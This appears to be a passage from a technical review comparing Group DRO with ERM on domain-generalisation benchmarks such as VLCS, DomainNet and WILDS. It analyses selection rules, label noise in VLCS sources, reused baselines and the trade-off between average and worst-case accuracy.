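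The SUN09 result is harder to dismiss. The drop of 3.9 points is about four times its standard error, and the 2020 runs also show a drop there, of 2.1 points. If SUN09 had been the only source tested, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But there were four sources, which raises the probability that at least one would show such a difference to about 8%. The result also depends on the selection rule, as the differences between Group DRO and ERM in all seven comparisons show:

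| Runs and selection rule | Caltech101 | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020, training-domain | +0.1 | −0.8 | −2.1 | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| 2020, leave-one-domain-out | +1.4 | −1.3 | +3.1 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| 2020, test-domain | +0.1 | +1.2 | −4.5 | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| Later, training-domain | −0.4 | −0.9 | −3.9 | +2.1 | −0.8 |
| Later, leave-one-domain-out | +0.1 | +3.8 | +0.2 | −1.4 | +0.7 |
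| Later, test-domain | +0.1 | −2.0 | +1.9 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 2024 rerun, test-domain | −0.3 | +1.1 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Under leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, Group DRO does better than ERM on SUN09 in both sets of runs. Under test-domain validation, it is 4.5 points worse in one set and 1.9 points better in the other. LabelMe is the worst held-out source in every row for both methods, but Group DRO's effect on it ranges from −2.0 to +3.8 points. So Group DRO doesn't help the worst held-out source under training-domain validation, but it can help it under other kinds of validation.

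The mean of the seven average differences is close to zero. Group DRO probably has little effect on overall accuracy on VLCS, though it could raise or lower it by a point or so. It may cause a real loss on SUN09 under training-domain validation, but that would depend on which models this rule selects.

Accuracy figures alone can't explain such a loss in accuracy. When SUN09 is held out, Group DRO trains on Caltech101, LabelMe and VOC2007. If LabelMe had the highest training loss, it would receive the most weight. This could reduce accuracy on SUN09 if the high training loss came from wrong labels instead of difficult scenes. Checking this would require the group weights from those runs and an inspection of LabelMe's labels.

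### DomainNet, where the loss is large

On DomainNet, Group DRO trails ERM by far more than chance would explain. In the 2020 runs with training-domain validation, ERM scored 41.2% ± 0.2 and Group DRO 33.7% ± 0.2. Group DRO came last among the nine methods under all three selection rules, including the one that used test images. The last three columns below give the share of ERM's accuracy that Group DRO lost in each set of runs, so a drop from 50% to 40% is a loss of 20%.

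| Held-out domain | ERM, 2020 | Group DRO, 2020 | Difference | Share lost, 2020 | Share lost, later | Share lost, 2024 rerun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clip art | 58.4 | 47.8 | −10.6 | 18% | 19% | 9% |
| Infographics | 19.2 | 17.1 | −2.1 | 11% | 7% | 3% |
| Paintings | 46.3 | 36.6 | −9.7 | 21% | 28% | 8% |
| Quick drawings | 12.8 | 8.8 | −4.0 | 31% | 24% | 8% |
| Real photographs | 60.6 | 51.5 | −9.1 | 15% | 13% | 9% |
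| Sketches | 49.7 | 40.7 | −9.0 | 18% | 19% | 8% |

Accuracy falls on all six held-out domains, so no single domain is responsible for the average loss. Without clip art, which has the largest drop, the average loss is still 6.8 points.

A single difficult domain could still reduce accuracy by attracting most of the weight whenever it is one of the five training domains, but the 2020 runs suggest that quick drawings are not that domain. If they were, the share of accuracy lost should be smaller when quick drawings are held out, because the model no longer trains on them. It was instead highest in that case. Models do very badly on quick drawings as a new domain, but low accuracy on an unseen domain doesn't mean that its training loss will be high once the model has examples to learn from.

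Infographics are a better candidate. In all three sets of runs, Group DRO's accuracy fell below ERM's by the smallest percentage when infographics were held out of training. This evidence is indirect, because holding out infographics also makes them the test domain, and Group DRO may do less harm on that kind of image. Infographics also can't be the full explanation, since Group DRO's accuracy was still 11% lower than ERM's with infographics held out in 2020. They may account for part of the damage, with other difficult domains getting the weight when infographics are absent.

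DomainNet also allows much larger differences in loss than VLCS. A model that guesses at random has a cross-entropy of 5.8 on DomainNet's 345 classes and 1.6 on VLCS's five. If one domain's loss stays 1 higher than another's throughout training, its weight is about 150 times the other's after 5,000 steps, even with η = 0.001. Small values of η can keep the weights nearly equal on VLCS, so that Group DRO behaves like ERM, but the random search may not contain any setting that does this on DomainNet.

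Krueger and colleagues' method, which penalises differences between domain losses, had the same problem. It scored 33.6% on DomainNet in the later runs, close to Group DRO's 33.3%, although its standard error was much larger, at 2.9. On VLCS it scored 78.3%, slightly higher than ERM. Pushing losses towards equality probably reduces accuracy only slightly when domains are similarly difficult, and much more when they are not.

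Eastwood, Robey and colleagues argue in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) that training for the worst domain tends to produce overly conservative models. A conservative model is somewhat less accurate on easy domains but more accurate on hard ones. On DomainNet, however, Group DRO lost accuracy on the hard domains, infographics and quick drawings, as well as on the easy ones.

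In the 2024 rerun, Group DRO lost only 2.6 points on average on DomainNet. The frozen features probably limited how much harm it could do, and with 500 steps its weights had less time to move apart. Both changes happened together, so their effects can't be separated. ERM's score was also much lower than before, at 33.5%. Wong and colleagues reduced each image's features to 32 or 64 numbers, which is probably too few to distinguish 345 classes well.

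Some evidence suggests that Group DRO does badly on DomainNet even when it has trained on the test domain. Yeom and colleagues reprint results on versions of the benchmarks in which some classes have few training examples. On the DomainNet version, average accuracy is 58.6% for ERM and 53.6% for Group DRO. On the VLCS version, Group DRO is slightly ahead, by 76.7% to 76.3%. The models seem to have trained on all the domains, because ERM's accuracy on the PACS version is 97.1%, far higher than any average on held-out PACS domains. If so, Group DRO's poor result on DomainNet is at least partly due to how it learns from the training domains.

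### PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita

The largest difference between ERM and Group DRO on PACS is 1.6 points, in the 2020 runs with training-domain validation, and it comes from the sketch domain. ERM scored 79.1% on held-out sketches and Group DRO 72.1%, while Group DRO was better on cartoons and photographs. In the later runs, the difference on sketches shrank to one point. Group DRO was slightly ahead on PACS in both sets of runs under test-domain validation, so the first result is weak evidence about the method.

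Of the five benchmarks, OfficeHome shows the smallest differences between the two methods. They are within 0.6 points of each other in all seven comparisons, and Group DRO is ahead in two. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between repetitions. The 0.6-point gain in the 2024 rerun is four times its reported standard error, but that error does not include the variation from training the large network.

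On TerraIncognita, Group DRO and ERM differ much more on individual domains. In the 2020 runs with training-domain validation, their averages were almost equal, but Group DRO was 5.4 points better than ERM at one camera location and 3.6 points worse at another. Under leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, Group DRO reached 31.8% accuracy at one location, compared with 47.5% for ERM. This result accounts for the entire 3.7-point difference between their averages, because Group DRO was slightly ahead over the other three locations.

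Under training-domain validation, Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst held-out location in TerraIncognita from 37.6% with ERM to 40.1%. Under the other selection rule that avoids test images, Group DRO lowered it from 38.3% to 31.8%. Neither result is strong evidence of how Group DRO would perform at a fifth location, because the comparison covers only four cameras and the results vary so much with the selection rule.

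### Test images and the ranking of methods

Researchers disagree about whether test images should be used for model selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject the practice because in real use nobody has labelled images from the new domain. Wong and colleagues use it anyway, arguing that training-domain validation assumes similar training and test data, when the aim is to handle data that differ. Test-domain validation shows what a method can achieve with well-chosen settings. The other two rules show what a user could expect without access to the new domain, which is more relevant to anyone deciding whether to use Group DRO on a new photo collection.

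Using different validation rules for two methods can make a small difference between them look large. In the 2020 runs on TerraIncognita, Group DRO scored 53.1% with test-domain validation, 5.9 points above ERM's 47.2% with training-domain validation. When both methods use the same rule, Group DRO leads by 0.4 points or ERM leads by 0.2, depending on the rule.

The ranking of methods on VLCS is similarly unstable. In 2020, Group DRO came seventh of nine under training-domain validation, third under leave-one-domain-out cross-validation and eighth under test-domain validation. Under the same three procedures, ERM came sixth, seventh and joint fifth, and a method designed to make each class's features similar across domains came second, last and first. Rankings based on differences of about a point are very weak evidence of which method is better.

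The overall ranking depends heavily on DomainNet. In 2020, Group DRO had the lowest average over all seven datasets under training-domain validation, at 65.5% compared with 67.0% for ERM. About three quarters of that gap comes from DomainNet, where Group DRO did much worse than ERM. The two were close on most of the other datasets.

### Pretraining and outside images

Pretraining adds about 22 points to ERM's average on VLCS, a far larger effect than the choice between ERM and Group DRO. Both methods start from the same pretrained network, so pretraining doesn't directly favour either. But it may make their results more alike, since both begin with features that already work well on photographs.

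Hemati and colleagues added still more outside information by using Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a very large collection of images, to create pictures that blend the training domains. They then trained with ERM on both the original and generated pictures. Accuracy on held-out LabelMe rose from 64.3% to 75.7% under training-domain validation, a much larger change than any from Group DRO there. The gain suggests that wrong labels in LabelMe, however common, are not enough on their own to keep accuracy at the usual level of about 65%.

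The same result raises a question about leakage. Hemati and colleagues looked for near-duplicates and found that some generated pictures closely resembled real images from the test domain. They argue that the method works partly because the generated pictures fill the gap between domains. But if a generator can produce images close to those in the test domain, that domain is no longer unseen in the sense the benchmark requires. A comparison with Group DRO, which used only the benchmark's own images and a network pretrained on ImageNet, then measures the effect of the extra data as well as that of the training method.

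### Old baselines in new papers

Papers from 2026 still compare new methods with the old DomainBed scores. Yeom and colleagues list 77.5% for ERM and 76.7% for Group DRO on VLCS, the same figures that Hemati and colleagues reprinted in 2023. Their own method scores 81.0%. They also add its components to ERM one at a time, and the baseline ERM scores in that test match the old ones too, both for the average and for the worst source.

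Reusing published baselines saves a great deal of computation. A gain of 3.5 points on VLCS is larger than the usual variation between runs, but some of it could come from newer software or more careful tuning. ERM improved considerably when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz first ran it with a larger network, stronger image augmentation and a systematic hyperparameter search. Their ERM scored 77.4% on VLCS, compared with 75.9% for the best previously published method. They added that some older methods might also improve under the same conditions.

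The repeated figures can also make the evidence about Group DRO look stronger than it is. Many papers list it 0.8 points below ERM on VLCS, but those that copy results from the same runs all rely on three repetitions of one experiment, under the selection rule that suits Group DRO least.

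## Experiments with noisy labels, and the labels in VLCS itself

Wrong labels in one of the other VLCS sources might explain the drop in accuracy on held-out SUN09, if they lead Group DRO to give that source more weight. Small experiments with deliberately added label noise clearly show that Group DRO can give more weight to a badly labelled group, but the evidence that this happens in VLCS is less direct.

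### One noisy group among three

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (*Focus on the Common Good*, 2021) compared Group DRO with their own Common Gradient Descent (CGD), which favours groups whose updates also lower the loss of the other groups. They started with linear classifiers and artificial data. Each example has two random features, and its label depends on whether their sum is positive. The same rule holds in all three groups, which have 450, 450 and 100 training examples. Piratla and colleagues then flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups and left the test labels clean.

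A linear classifier with two features can't memorise the flipped labels. At best, it gives the recorded label a probability of 0.8 when the label is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, so its average loss on the noisy group is 0.50, while its loss on the clean groups can get close to zero. The noisy group therefore kept the highest loss, and Group DRO trained almost entirely on it, so the 550 examples in the clean groups had very little influence.

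On clean test data, the worst-group loss was 0.35 for Group DRO and 0.25 for CGD, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.02 over six runs. The variance of the learned parameters between runs was about six times as high for Group DRO, as one might expect from a method that uses less than half of its data. The higher loss doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. Training on labels that are wrong 20% of the time pushes predicted probabilities towards 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.22 on a clean test example even when the answer is right.

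Piratla and colleagues compared Group DRO only with CGD in this experiment, not with ERM. ERM would probably have done better than Group DRO. Under ERM, the noisy group would have 45% of the weight, and 9% of the labels would be wrong, compared with nearly 20% when Group DRO trains on the noisy group alone.

### Rotated rules and a reversing cue

The highest loss can be unreliable for reasons other than wrong labels. In another experiment, each group had its own labelling rule. The boundary between the two classes rotated by 30 degrees from the left group to the centre group, and by another 30 degrees from the centre group to the right group. The left and centre groups had 499 training examples each, and the right group had two.

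The centre rule is the best compromise, since it misclassifies a sixth of the examples in each outer group. Group DRO split its weight equally between the outer groups, which would also lead to the centre rule if both groups were large. But one of them had only two examples, which carried half of the weight and were too few to locate a boundary. CGD put most of its weight on the centre group and had a lower worst-group loss.

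ERM would have put almost no weight on the right group, so it would have settled about halfway between the left and centre rules and misclassified about a quarter of the right group. The extra weight that group DRO gave the right group was therefore justified, but the group had too few examples for that weight to work well.

The last of the three experiments added a misleading cue. The cue matched the label in every example in one group of 490, in 60% of examples in another group of 490, and in none in a group of 20. Piratla and colleagues also made the two genuine features less reliable in the first group. Over the whole training set, the cue and the genuine features each predicted about 80% of the labels.

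Group DRO balanced its weight between the group where the cue always worked and the group where it always failed. This can stop a model from relying on the cue, but each of the 20 examples in the small group then counts about 25 times as much as an example in the large group. CGD trained mostly on the group where the cue was nearly useless. The table gives worst-group test losses, with standard deviations over six runs.

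| Experiment | Group sizes | Where Group DRO put its weight | Group DRO | CGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy labels | 450, 450, 100 | The noisy group | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Rotated rules | 499, 499, 2 | The two outer groups | 0.77 ± 0.14 | 0.59 ± 0.05 |
| Reversing cue | 490, 490, 20 | The groups where the cue always works or always fails | 0.70 ± 0.16 | 0.43 ± 0.06 |

### The same problems with handwritten digits

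Piratla and colleagues repeated the three experiments with images of handwritten digits and a larger network, ResNet-18. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the groups had 4,900, 4,900 and 200 training images. For the rotation experiment, they rotated the digits in two of the groups by 30 and 60 degrees. For the cue experiment, they coloured the digits.

The noise was much heavier than before. They describe all the labels in one large group as randomly flipped, which probably means that each label was flipped with probability one half. If they had reversed every label, nearly half of the training set would have contradicted the rest, and the accuracies below would be hard to explain.

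| Experiment | Group DRO, average | CGD, average | Group DRO, worst group | CGD, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy labels | 86.0 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 88.8 |
| Rotated digits | 90.5 | 92.1 | 80.6 | 85.0 |
| Coloured digits | 95.4 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 96.4 |

CGD's worst-group accuracy was higher in all three, by 1.4 to 4.4 points. In the noise experiment, average and worst-group accuracy are almost the same because the test images in the three groups differ only by chance. Useless labels throughout one group lowered Group DRO's accuracy by only about three points relative to CGD. Piratla and colleagues used an L2 penalty of 1 in that experiment. This is far above DomainBed's range and makes the labels harder to memorise.

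They suspect that uneven label noise also affects two satellite-image datasets: FMoW, where the task is to classify land use, and PovertyMap, where it is to estimate wealth. On FMoW, worst-region accuracy was 30.8% for Group DRO and 32.3% for ERM. But the training groups were years, while the suspected noise varies between regions, so the group weights could not have singled out a badly labelled region.

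### The labels in VLCS

In *Noise-Aware Generalization*, Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) inspected the VLCS labels and counted the images they considered noisy in each class and source. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Source | Images | Noisy | All classes | Bird | Car | Chair | Dog | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech101 | 1,415 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
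| VOC2007 | 3,376 | 479 | 14% | 9% | 19% | 34% | 26% | 4% |
| SUN09 | 3,286 | 1,402 | 43% | 57% | 59% | 18% | 81% | 50% |
| LabelMe | 2,659 | 1,589 | 60% | 25% | 46% | 69% | 58% | 75% |

Almost a third of the collection is noisy by this count, but the proportion varies widely between sources. Caltech101 has only one noisy image, which shows a bird photographed with a person. In LabelMe, three quarters of the images labelled "person" are noisy.

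The main problem with these labels, according to Wang and colleagues, is that images contain objects from several of the five classes but have a label for only one. More than 80% of the noisy "person" images in LabelMe also contain cars. Other images have the right label but barely show the object. Many of the people in SUN09 are very small, and some of the cars in LabelMe are incomplete or hard to make out at night. Only a few images lack the labelled object altogether. Any count of noisy labels depends on how small an object has to be before its label is considered noisy.

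In VLCS, a street photograph with a car and a pedestrian could correctly be labelled either "car" or "person". The model's probabilities for the five classes must sum to one, so it can't give both labels a high probability. If half of such photographs have each label and nothing in them indicates which, the best it can do is give each of these two labels a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Its predictions will be wrong for half of these photographs even if it recognises both objects.

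If the label on every noisy LabelMe image were a coin toss of this kind, accuracy on LabelMe could not exceed about 70%. Hemati and colleagues reached 75.7% on held-out LabelMe by adding generated training images, so some of the noisy labels must be predictable, perhaps because the labelled object is usually the larger one.

Labels can also follow a convention within a source. The notes by Wang and colleagues suggest that LabelMe usually labels a picture of a person and a car as "person". VOC2007 seems to label such pictures "car" more often, since most of its 133 noisy car images contain people and only 61 "person" images are noisy. A model can learn LabelMe's convention and have a low loss there, but the same convention would lower its accuracy on VOC2007. Extra weight on LabelMe would then reinforce a systematic mistake rather than make the model fit random noise.

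### Runs with extra noise

In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) added random label noise to the training domains of several benchmarks and compared methods in DomainBed. They chose settings using images from the test domain. Lu and Wang later ran a similar comparison but chose settings using images from the training domains. The table gives average accuracy over the held-out domains.

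| Dataset and added noise | Study | ERM | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLCS, 25% | Qiao and Low | 71.9 | 71.2 |
| VLCS, 25% | Lu and Wang | 77.4 | 77.3 |
| OfficeHome, 10% | Qiao and Low | 62.2 | 61.3 |
| OfficeHome, 25% | Lu and Wang | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| PACS, 25% | Qiao and Low | 74.5 | 74.7 |
| PACS, 25% | Lu and Wang | 76.7 | 77.0 |

ERM and Group DRO are within a point of each other in every row, but the two studies differ far more. With 25% noise on VLCS, Qiao and Low's models lost about six points compared with the usual clean scores, while Lu and Wang's models lost almost nothing. Early stopping may be part of the reason. Qiao and Low did not use it in these runs, whereas Lu and Wang say they used it to keep their models from fitting as many wrong labels. On PACS, Lu and Wang found that a network trained for longer fitted more of the wrong labels and became less accurate on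 the held-out domain.

The results for single VLCS sources are no more consistent. In Qiao and Low's runs, Group DRO matched ERM's accuracy on held-out Caltech101 and was 0.3 points lower on LabelMe, 0.8 lower on SUN09 and 1.7 lower on VOC2007.

Lu and Wang point out that Group DRO did best of all the methods on one domain, with 74.0% against 72.3% for ERM. They label this domain "C", which normally means Caltech101, but their column labels are probably wrong. The column labelled "V" has accuracies of 97% to 99%, which fit Caltech101 and are far above the usual results on VOC2007. DomainBed's usual order of domains suggests that "C" is SUN09, though it could be VOC2007. The gain of 1.7 points is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.5.

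The researchers added the same proportion of noise to every training domain, so these experiments can't show what happens when one source is noisier than the others. Uniform noise raises all the losses by similar amounts, so it has little effect on the group weights. *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) also adds random noise at rates of 10% and 25% to VLCS and OfficeHome. A closer test would use VLCS to repeat the experiment by Piratla and colleagues, with extra noise in one source at a time.

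Group DRO can even outperform ERM under uniform noise. Qiao and Low also trained on coloured digits, where colour is a misleading cue. Without noise, ERM and Group DRO both reached about 97% accuracy. With 25% noise, ERM fell to 39.5% and Group DRO to 48.3%. They suggest that Group DRO memorises wrong labels more slowly at first because it concentrates on the worst group. When they trained four times as long, Group DRO memorised them too.

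### From noisy labels to lower accuracy

According to the noise explanation for VLCS, a source with noisy labels has a high loss, so Group DRO gives it a large weight, and that weight makes the network's features worse. Agarwal and Zhang proved that noise alone can determine which model a worst-case objective selects, so this explanation is possible in principle, but each step needs its own evidence.

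LabelMe has the noisiest labels in VLCS and the lowest accuracy when held out, but we can't infer its loss as a training source from that accuracy. Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from training on VLCS with UNICON, an existing method that treats an image as clean when its label agrees with the network's predictions. UNICON accepted mostly LabelMe images and rejected most of SUN09, even though their inspection found more noise in LabelMe. In another test, on the "person" class with Caltech101 held out, the strictest selection favoured VOC2007, the cleanest of the three training sources.

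A domain with a higher loss therefore need not have noisier labels. SUN09 may simply be harder to learn. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example in which a correctly labelled dog in an unusual style has a loss of 0.67 and a mislabelled image has a loss of 0.65.

Under the update rule, a domain gets a large weight if its loss stays higher than the others' for long enough. Suppose SUN09 is held out and every noisy image adds a loss of 0.69 that training can't remove. The noise then adds 0.41 to LabelMe's average loss, 0.10 to VOC2007's and almost nothing to Caltech101's. If the sources are otherwise equally difficult, LabelMe has 75% of the weight after 5,000 steps with a step size of 0.001, and nearly all of the weight with a step size of 0.01.

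But if the network memorises the noisy labels early, the differences disappear and the weights stop changing. With the larger step size, a difference that lasted only 500 steps would still give LabelMe 75% of the weight. The outcome depends on how quickly the network memorises the labels, which nobody seems to have measured on VLCS. Nobody seems to have published group weights from a VLCS run either, so the claim that Group DRO favours LabelMe is an inference.

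The best evidence on whether large weights lead to worse features comes from methods that weight individual examples. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) reports that, as label noise increased, several such methods quickly fell to 50% accuracy in every group, the same as guessing, and attributes this to their giving too much weight to the noisy examples. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) finds that JTT, which gives extra weight to examples with a high loss, mainly picked out mislabelled examples and then memorised them. On noisy versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, JTT did significantly worse than a method that restricts which examples can get extra weight.

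Group DRO can't selectively upweight mislabelled images in this way. When it gives more weight to LabelMe, each of the 1,070 clean images there gains as much weight as each noisy one, so the damage should be milder.

Label noise can also make a network more likely to rely on a misleading cue. Qiao and Low show this by counting the labels that the network has to memorise. In a dataset of 1,000 examples with two classes, for example, a cue might be right 95% of the time. With clean labels, a model that uses only the cue must memorise 50 examples, and a model that uses the genuine features must memorise none. If 25% of the labels are flipped, these counts rise to 275 and 250. The difference falls from 50 examples to 25, so a network is more likely to rely on the cue if the cue is easier to learn. This applies to ERM too, and VLCS has no cue as strong as the one in the example.

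Correcting the labels is another way to test the effect of noise. Wang and colleagues compared images with a high loss to typical images of each class in other sources, and relabelled them accordingly. This raised accuracy on the held-out VLCS sources from 84.6% to 86.8% for ERM, and from 84.4% to 87.0% for Krueger and colleagues' method, which penalises differences in loss between domains. Noisy labels evidently do some harm, but only slightly more to the method that tries to equalise the losses. Wang and colleagues did not test Group DRO.

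The results across the held-out sources also don't fit the chain well. LabelMe is the noisiest training source whenever Caltech101, SUN09 or VOC2007 is held out, so if noise were attracting the weight and spoiling the features, accuracy should fall on all three. On clean VLCS with training-domain validation, it fell clearly on SUN09 but rose by about two points on VOC2007. The bias in LabelMe's labels towards "person" over "car" should also have lowered accuracy on VOC2007.

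### Memorised labels, class balance and chance

Memorisation could explain why Group DRO and ERM have such similar overall scores on VLCS, since it leaves the group weights with little effect. Qiao and Low found that with 25% label noise on Waterbirds, ERM memorised 58.4% of the noisy labels and Group DRO 57.3%. Similar memorisation on VLCS would not, however, explain a drop on one source.

Class balance could explain the drop on SUN09 more specifically. Chairs make up 32% of its images, compared with 13% in VOC2007, 8% in Caltech101 and 3% in LabelMe. With SUN09 held out and equal weights on the other sources, chairs account for about 8% of the training weight. If LabelMe had 75% of the weight, as in the earlier calculation, their share would drop to about 5%. The model would then be less likely to predict "chair", even though chairs are common in SUN09. If accuracy on chairs alone fell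 by about 12 points, overall accuracy on SUN09 would fall by 3.9 points, the largest drop under training-domain validation.

This explanation still requires a large weight on LabelMe, but difficult scenes could produce that weight as easily as noisy labels. The effect would also appear in per-class accuracy, which the benchmark scores don't include. Like the noise explanation, this one doesn't fit VOC2007 well, where birds and dogs make up 22% of the images, compared with less than 5% in LabelMe.

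The difference between Group DRO and ERM on clean SUN09 may be due entirely to chance, because it varies so much with the run and the selection rule. If some mechanism reliably damaged the features, Group DRO should not match or beat ERM so often.

Recording the group weights throughout training would help identify the cause. If they stay close to a third each, neither noise nor class balance can explain a drop through the weights, and chance becomes the most likely cause. If LabelMe receives most of the weight, researchers could compare its average loss on noisy and clean images to find the source of the high loss.

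They could then remove LabelMe's noisy images and repeat the run. As a control, they would remove the same number of images from each class at random, because removing the noisy ones also changes the class balance and leaves LabelMe with only 28 chairs and 18 dogs. If noise is responsible, removing the noisy images should restore more of the accuracy on SUN09 than removing random ones.

A further test would limit the group weights directly. Cao and colleagues study an objective with an optional penalty for moving away from equal weights. Their theory covers only a single neuron, but the same penalty could be used when training on VLCS. If excessive weight on LabelMe is the problem, accuracy on SUN09 should recover as the penalty increases.

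## Average and worst-case accuracy measured side by side

A lower average may be worth accepting if worst-case accuracy rises, as it does on Waterbirds and CelebA. On domain benchmarks such as VLCS, papers usually report only the average, so they don't show whether Group DRO protects worst-case accuracy. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects data from hospitals, satellites, online comments and other real sources, and several of its official scores measure the worst case.

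### ERM and Group DRO on WILDS

Piratla and colleagues compared the two methods on four of the WILDS datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Training groups | Test data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumours in images of tissue | 3 hospitals | Another hospital |
| FMoW | Classify land use in satellite images | 11 years | Later years |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images of Africa | 13 countries | Other countries |
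| CivilComments | Recognise toxic online comments | 4 combinations of label and identity mention | New comments of the same kinds |

Each dataset has its own score. For Camelyon17 it is average accuracy at the new hospital, which is not a worst-case score. For FMoW it is accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst, and *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) notes that this excludes the catch-all region "Other". PovertyMap uses the lower of two Pearson correlations between predicted and actual wealth, one for urban areas and one for rural areas. For CivilComments, *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) defines the score as the lowest accuracy on any of 16 slices, each pairing a label with an identity. The slices overlap because a comment can mention more than one identity.

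The table shows the results with standard deviations across runs. PovertyMap appears twice because it also has a test on new images from the training countries.

| Dataset and score | Runs | ERM | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camelyon17, average accuracy | 10 | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 68.4 ± 7.3 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 3 | 32.3 ± 1.2 | 30.8 ± 0.8 |
| PovertyMap, worst correlation, new countries | 5 | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.39 ± 0.06 |
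| PovertyMap, worst correlation, training countries | 5 | 0.57 ± 0.07 | 0.54 ± 0.11 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 5 | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 70.0 ± 2.0 |

Group DRO leads only on CivilComments, by 14 points, which is more than seven times the standard error. The other differences could all be due to chance. On Camelyon17, for example, the gap of 1.9 points is smaller than its standard error of about 3. These other results don't establish that Group DRO lowers worst-case accuracy, but they give no sign that it helps.

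Of the four official tests, only the one on CivilComments has the same groups as its training data, though in different proportions. The hospital, years and countries in the other three tests do not appear in their training data.

New groups can't be the whole explanation, because Group DRO didn't help on the training countries of PovertyMap either. Group DRO weights whole countries there, while the score compares urban with rural areas. Some errors that raise the loss also don't affect the correlation. If a model overestimates wealth by the same amount everywhere, correcting this lowers the loss but leaves the correlation unchanged. FMoW has a similar mismatch between groups and score, since its training groups are years and its score compares regions.

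Hospitals may also be the wrong groups for Camelyon17. In *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization*, Föll, Dubatovka and colleagues (2022) point out that the images vary with the patients, staining and scanning, and not necessarily with the hospital itself. Group DRO did improve on ERM when Delzer and Bender used an altered version of Camelyon17, with groups that combined the label and a misleading cue. The task was still to find tumours in tissue, but the same groups were present in training and testing. Accuracy averaged over the groups improved noticeably on most of their datasets.

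### Average and worst case from the same experiments

Few papers report both average and worst-case scores for both ERM and Group DRO. Föll and colleagues do so for CivilComments and PovertyMap, with the same worst-case figures as above. On FMoW, they report worst-region accuracies of 31.3% for ERM and 31.1% for Group DRO. Their FMoW average for Group DRO is identical to another method's, including the standard deviation, so it is probably a copying error and is omitted below.

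The PACS figures come from the results by held-out domain that Yeom and colleagues reprint. Two more rows use altered versions of PACS and VLCS from *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022). The income figures come from *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), where the groups combine race with high or low income.

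| Test | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst | Group DRO, worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CivilComments | 92.1 | 89.9 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| PovertyMap, new countries (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.4 | 79.3 | 78.3 |
| Altered PACS | 57.2 | 58.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| Altered VLCS | 55.9 | 57.6 | 37.9 | 37.6 |
| Income | 54.7 | 69.5 | 8.2 | 56.1 |

On PovertyMap and PACS, Group DRO scores lower than ERM both on average and in the worst case. It was slightly less accurate on all four held-out PACS domains, so it would trail ERM in those runs however the domains were weighted in the average. On VLCS, in the later DomainBed runs with training-domain validation, its average accuracy and its accuracy on LabelMe, the worst source, were both just under a point lower than ERM's.

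Salaudeen and Koyejo altered VLCS by turning the photo source into a misleading cue. They merged the classes into two, living things and objects. In one new domain, the living things come from SUN09 and the objects from LabelMe, and in another the sources are swapped. The third domain, VOC2007, is unchanged. They altered PACS in a similar way with cartoons and art paintings. Both methods scored below 50% on the swapped domains, except that Group DRO reached 50.9% on one of the two from VLCS. Group DRO raised worst-case accuracy by 6.5 points on PACS but barely changed it on VLCS. A misleading cue is therefore not enough for Group DRO to work well if the groups are still whole domains.

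On the income data, Group DRO raised both average and worst-group accuracy by a wide margin. ERM's average of 54.7% is surprisingly low, since about three quarters of the people in the data have low incomes and predicting a low income for everyone would be more accurate. The average probably weights every group equally, so that a group with about 1% of the people counts as much as the largest one. With such an average, improving the rare groups can easily raise both scores. Both also rose on Waterbirds when Piratla and colleagues averaged over the test images, which are more balanced than the training images. Average accuracy rose from 85.2% with ERM to 90.1% with Group DRO, and worst-group accuracy from 61.2% to 85.0%.

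### Many small groups

WILDS also has datasets with hundreds or thousands of domains. One of these, iWildCam, tests whether a model can identify animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, and each camera is a domain. Eastwood and colleagues trained on 243 cameras, tested on 48 others and measured the loss on each. The table shows how these losses were distributed. Lower losses are better, and only the worst tenth of cameras exceed the 90th percentile.

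| Method | Mean | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 2.18 | 3.36 | 5.54 |

Group DRO had a higher loss on both the typical camera and the worst one. Its only advantage in the table is a small one at the 75th percentile.

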